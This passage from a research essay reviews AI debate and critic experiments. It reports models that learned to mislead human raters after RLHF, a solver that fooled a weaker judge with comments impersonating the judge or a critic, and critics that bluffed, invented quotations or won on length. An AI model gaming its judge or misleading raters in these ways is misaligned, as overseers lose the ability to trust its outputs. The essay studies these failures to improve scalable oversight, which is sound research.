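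A scoring rule for human judges may have indirectly influenced the debating model. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a logarithmic rule that favours honest probabilities. Arnesen and colleagues trained their AI judge partly on those judges' decisions, and the AI judge's confidence then determined what the debating model learned. But they did not train a second AI judge on decisions made under a different rule, so the size of this influence is unknown.

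Models trained to argue against an opponent (debaters) learned different habits from models trained to argue alone (consultants). By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Debaters' success with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned to exploit quirks of one particular judge.

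Most of the benefit at the judging stage came from seeing both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates, 75% when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work, and 68% with a single consultant. Debates with one speech per side were about as informative as those with two. This may not hold for people, since another round improved judges' scores in Michael and colleagues' human debates.

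### Models that learn to mislead their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the worry behind the example of the physicist and the layperson. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Although nobody had trained the model to deceive, people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose after RLHF, by 24.1% on questions about the stories used in the debate experiments and by 18.3% on programming problems.

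For the story questions, Wen and colleagues based the reward on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two AI answers. The visitors aren't paid, so a badly designed bonus can't have caused the problem. Rewarding answers that look right seems to have been enough. Paying raters a fixed price per comparison may make the problem worse, because it gives them a reason to spend even less than three minutes on each.

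The same thing can happen when the rater is another model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model, the judge, accepted its answer. The solver's reward kept rising, but after a while its answers got worse. It learned to add comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it increasingly repeated the solver's reasoning.

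In a preliminary test, the researchers showed the judge two answers and asked it to choose the better one, as in ordinary RLHF. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. The judge preferred answers for reasons that had little to do with whether they were right, although people who collect preferences often assume that comparisons are easier than absolute judgements.

### Adding a critic to the training

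Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model with different instructions. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The solver no longer impersonated the judge, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer.

| What the solver had to do to earn a reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
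|---|---|
| Convince the judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Convince the judge despite a critic | 74.7% |
| Give the right answer, according to an answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy gap between relying on the judge and having an answer key, a small gain of two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with the critic, but fell without it. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate is much safer than one that reaches a similar accuracy only briefly.

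The critic also needed limits, because in early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The judge was too impressed by length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it, and they admit that a short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Parrish and colleagues' human judges were also too impressed by length, but less so.

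A related experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, had a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploited the judge more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas theirs still had much to learn. The two teams also used different models, problems and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

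The judge's strength seems to matter. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solver and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this weaker judge more reliable, though it had not helped with the normal judge. Carro and colleagues question training that relies on weaker AI judges without people, because most AI judges in their own experiments gained little from debate.

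In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training the models. A critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With a critic, the judges in these pairs accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

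Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest an inexpensive check that would also make sense for human critics. Before paying for thousands of critiques, a buyer could test whether the critics classify answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks what they write. They also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that further replies added nothing measurable.

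All of these experiments used problems whose answers a program could check, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. Developers need critics most for work such as long research reports, which have no answer key and where a persuasive but false objection may be much harder to recognise.

### Changing only the reward

With models, researchers can change the reward without changing anything else. Arnesen and colleagues compared debaters rewarded with the judge's confidence in their side with debaters rewarded with the logarithm of that confidence. For a human debater, this would be the difference between the linear and logarithmic scoring rules. The debaters trained on plain confidence won 59% of their debates against those trained on the logarithm. This shows which reward produced the more persuasive debater, but a developer would also want to know which one led the judge to the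 truth more often.

Kenton and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the reward the same. They told some critic models to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Both groups received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, and both became equally adversarial, nitpicking correct work. People may resist the incentive longer than a model does, but a buyer who asks critics for honesty and pays them for rejections should expect the pay to have some effect on their critiques.

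The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether by attacking a solution or defending it. This resembles paying a persuader for truth as well as persuasion. The critic improved only slowly. It could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the reward depended on its own verdict, so a lack of ability was probably not the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn which arguments worked. Paying human contributors for truth may be similarly ineffective if their listeners hardly respond to good arguments.

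None of the experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues, or Redwood varied human contributors' pay while keeping the task fixed. A modest change to Kaushik and colleagues' design would do this. Everyone would try to fool the same model and see its answers. Half of the workers, chosen at random, would earn $0.75 for five questions plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, and the others would earn a flat amount. About 27% of the questions in the original BERT group seem to have fooled the model, which added roughly 20 cents to the average pay for a set of five, so a flat rate of $0.95 would make the two groups' average pay about equal.

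The researchers would then train one model on each group's work and compare the models on both adversarial and ordinary tests. They should use all the valid questions, including the failures, because keeping only the successes would hide part of the bonus's effect. They should compare the groups at equal numbers of questions and at equal spending, because a bonus might change how much people write without changing how useful each question is. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 on their entire study, a sixth of the prize money in Gray Swan's October 2026 contest.

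The number of workers would matter more than the number of questions. When a few people write most of the data, as in Anthropic's 2022 study, one inventive worker assigned by chance to the bonus group could make the bonus look effective. The researchers could limit how much each person writes and run the comparison several times with new workers.
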